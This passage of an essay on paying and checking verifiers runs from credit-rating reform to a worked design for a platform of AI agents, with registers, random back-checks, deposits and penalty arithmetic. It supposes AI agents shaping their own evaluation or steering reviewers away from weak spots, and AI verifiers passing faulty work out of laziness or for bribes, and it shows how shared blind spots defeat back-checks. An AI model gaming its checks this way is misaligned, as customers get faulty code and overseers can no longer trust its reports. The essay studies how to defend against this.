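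Pooling only part of the money is weaker. The law professor Robert Rhee suggested taking a share of the largest rating agencies' revenue and paying it back as a bonus for accuracy. Dyess replies that an agency could ignore the bonus and make more by giving issuers the ratings they wanted.

Flat fees give a checker little reason to work carefully. The SEC asked whether a board should hold back half of a rating fee, pay it out over the life of the bond, and keep whatever is still unpaid if the bond defaults. It also described a system in which any agency may rate a bond, the issuer pays into a fund, and the bondholders divide the money among the agencies whose work they value. This system rewards careful work if the bondholders want accuracy, but life insurers that benefit from generous ratings would reward the agencies that give them.

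### A register of every check

A register stops the checked party from hiding rejections, so a shop owner can distinguish code that passed its first review from code that was rejected before it was approved. Suppose 5 percent of jobs are faulty, and reviewers approve 90 percent of sound code and 20 percent of faulty code, with independent errors. If the first review approves the code, the chance that it is faulty is about 1 percent. If the same unchanged code was rejected twice before it was approved, the chance is 43 percent.

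The SEC adopted a similar requirement in 2014. Companies that issue or underwrite asset-backed securities must publish the findings of any outside due diligence report they obtain. The duty begins only when a company obtains a report, so it could first ask several reviewers informally what they think, then commission a report from the most encouraging one. A platform can prevent this more easily than a securities regulator can, by blocking its agents from contacting reviewers outside the register.

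A register can also discourage useful checks. If rejections stay on record permanently, an agent may not ask for a second review of code it has doubts about. Recording repairs next to the rejections would reduce this problem.

### Using the checked party's knowledge

The checked party can still share what it knows without choosing its own reviewer. The payments agent could tell the platform that it had guessed how retries work, and the platform could then choose a reviewer that simulates dropped connections. A separate fund would pay for the review.

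*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) works out what this separation requires when an AI model handles all the steps. In one example, firms offer to move a client's computer system, and a single model reads their proposals, picks a firm, decides whether the work succeeded and sets the payment. A firm could write its proposal to influence all of those decisions. Della Penna's rule is that a report may influence the decision but "must not write its own answer key".

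Honest advice is guaranteed to pay best if

*γ* > *D* + 2*Lε*.

- *γ* is how much more the adviser expects to earn from honest advice than from any other, if it can't influence its own evaluation.
- *D* is the most it could gain from the decision itself, such as a referral fee.
- *L* is the most that the evaluation can change its pay.
- *ε* is the most that its own report can shift the probability of any evaluation result.

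Say *γ* is $10, *D* is $4 and *L* is $20. If the report can shift the evaluation by 10 percentage points, the right side is $8 and the guarantee holds. At 20 points, the right side is $12 and the guarantee fails. Multiplying the adviser's pay by ten restores it, because *γ* rises to $100 and the right side rises only to $84, with the $4 referral fee unchanged. At 30 points, no increase in pay can help, because 2*Lε* grows in proportion to pay and is always larger than *γ*.

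If the platform replaces the evaluator's verdict with an independent check in a random quarter of cases, the 30 points fall to 22.5, and the guarantee holds again at the higher pay.

The agent could still use its advice to steer the reviewer away from a weak spot, so the reviewer should also test some parts of the code that the agent didn't mention.

### A platform with 10,000 tasks a week

Suppose a platform's agents complete 10,000 tasks a week, and 1,000 of them are high-risk, such as payments code. Of these, 5 percent contain a fault that would cost the customer $1,000. The platform combines several of the designs:

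- High-risk work can't reach the customer until it passes a $3 check.
- The platform draws the verifier by lot, once per task, and pays it the same fee for a pass or a fail.
- A second examiner carefully repeats a random 2 percent of the passes, at $30 each.
- A random 1 percent of low-risk tasks also get a $3 check, in case the platform has classified some wrongly.

If verifiers catch 80 percent of faults and never reject sound work, they reject 40 tasks a week and let 10 faulty ones through. The agents repair the 40 and have them checked again.

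| Weekly cost | Number | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checks on high-risk tasks | 1,000 | $3 | $3,000 |
| Checks on repaired work | 40 | $3 | $120 |
| Back-checks | 20 | $30 | $600 |
| Checks on low-risk tasks | 90 | $3 | $270 |
| All checks | | | $3,990 |

The gate costs about 40 cents per task and saves customers $40,000 a week. Extending it to all the low-risk tasks would cost almost $27,000 more. If 2 percent of those tasks had a fault that did $50 of damage, the total damage would be only $9,000, so the extra checks wouldn't be worth it.

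The back-checks are meant to keep the verifiers honest. If a verifier earns $1 by passing work it knows to be faulty, and the platform re-examines one pass in 50, the penalty on discovery must exceed $50 to deter this. If the back-check catches only 80 percent of faults, the penalty must exceed $62.50. If an agent offers a $5 bribe, the penalty must exceed $250 even if the back-check catches every fault. The platform can collect the penalty from a deposit.

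Laziness is harder to deter than corruption. A verifier that passes everything without looking may save $1 per job, or $100 per 100 jobs. Only one job in 20 is faulty, and a careful verifier would miss a fifth of those, so skipping the work adds just four false passes per 100 jobs. A 2 percent back-check finds 0.08 of them on average. To make skipping unprofitable, the penalty for each one found would have to exceed $1,250, which is very high for a service that charges $3.

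The platform could instead add jobs with known faults. If these made up 2 percent of a verifier's work, a lazy verifier would pass all of them and a careful one would pass only a fifth, so a penalty of just over $62.50 for each one passed would be enough. A careful verifier would still lose about 25 cents per job on average through honest mistakes and would have to add that to its price.

The platform doesn't have to repeat 2 percent of every verifier's passes. Li and Libgober (2026), in *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality*, study a manager who proposes projects to a board and wants any of them approved, good or bad. When verification is cheap and there is plenty of time, the board does best to verify less often as its deadline approaches, because a manager caught lying loses the chance of a later approval, and that chance becomes more valuable closer to the deadline.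 By the same reasoning, the platform could repeat 10 percent of a new verifier's passes and 1 percent of those of an established one with more to lose. The new verifier would then need a deposit of only a little over $10 to deter a $1 false pass, so it could afford to join.

All these figures assume that the second examiner can catch errors the verifier missed, but AI checkers miss many of the same errors. The next table shows how this overlap would affect the platform, and what the platform would gain by having a second $3 verifier check every high-risk task. The overlap in the middle row is close to that among the AI judges described earlier.

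| Missed faults that another checker also misses | Faults getting past two verifiers each week | Weekly gain from the second verifier, after its $3,000 cost | Honest mistakes that back-checks find in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 2 | $8,000 − $3,000 = $5,000 | About 8 |
| 70% | 7 | $3,000 − $3,000 = $0 | About 3 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 10 | $0 − $3,000 = −$3,000 | 0 |

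The last column is the most misleading for the platform. One verifier lets through 10 faults a week in every row, but the verifiers look better as the examiners share more blind spots. Penalties also deter less. If back-checks caught only 30 percent of false passes, the $50 penalty would have to rise to about $167 to deter as well. If a verifier knew that no back-check simulated dropped connections, no penalty would deter it from skipping that test too.

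Drawing from a longer list of verifiers won't help if they all miss the same things. The back-check needs a different method, such as a human tester, a live simulation or a search of payment records a month later, so it costs $30 here rather than $3.

A platform that earns a commission on accepted work would itself gain from lenient checks. Someone who doesn't share in the commission, such as an association of the platform's customers, should draw the 20 passes each week, choose who rechecks them and publish the results.
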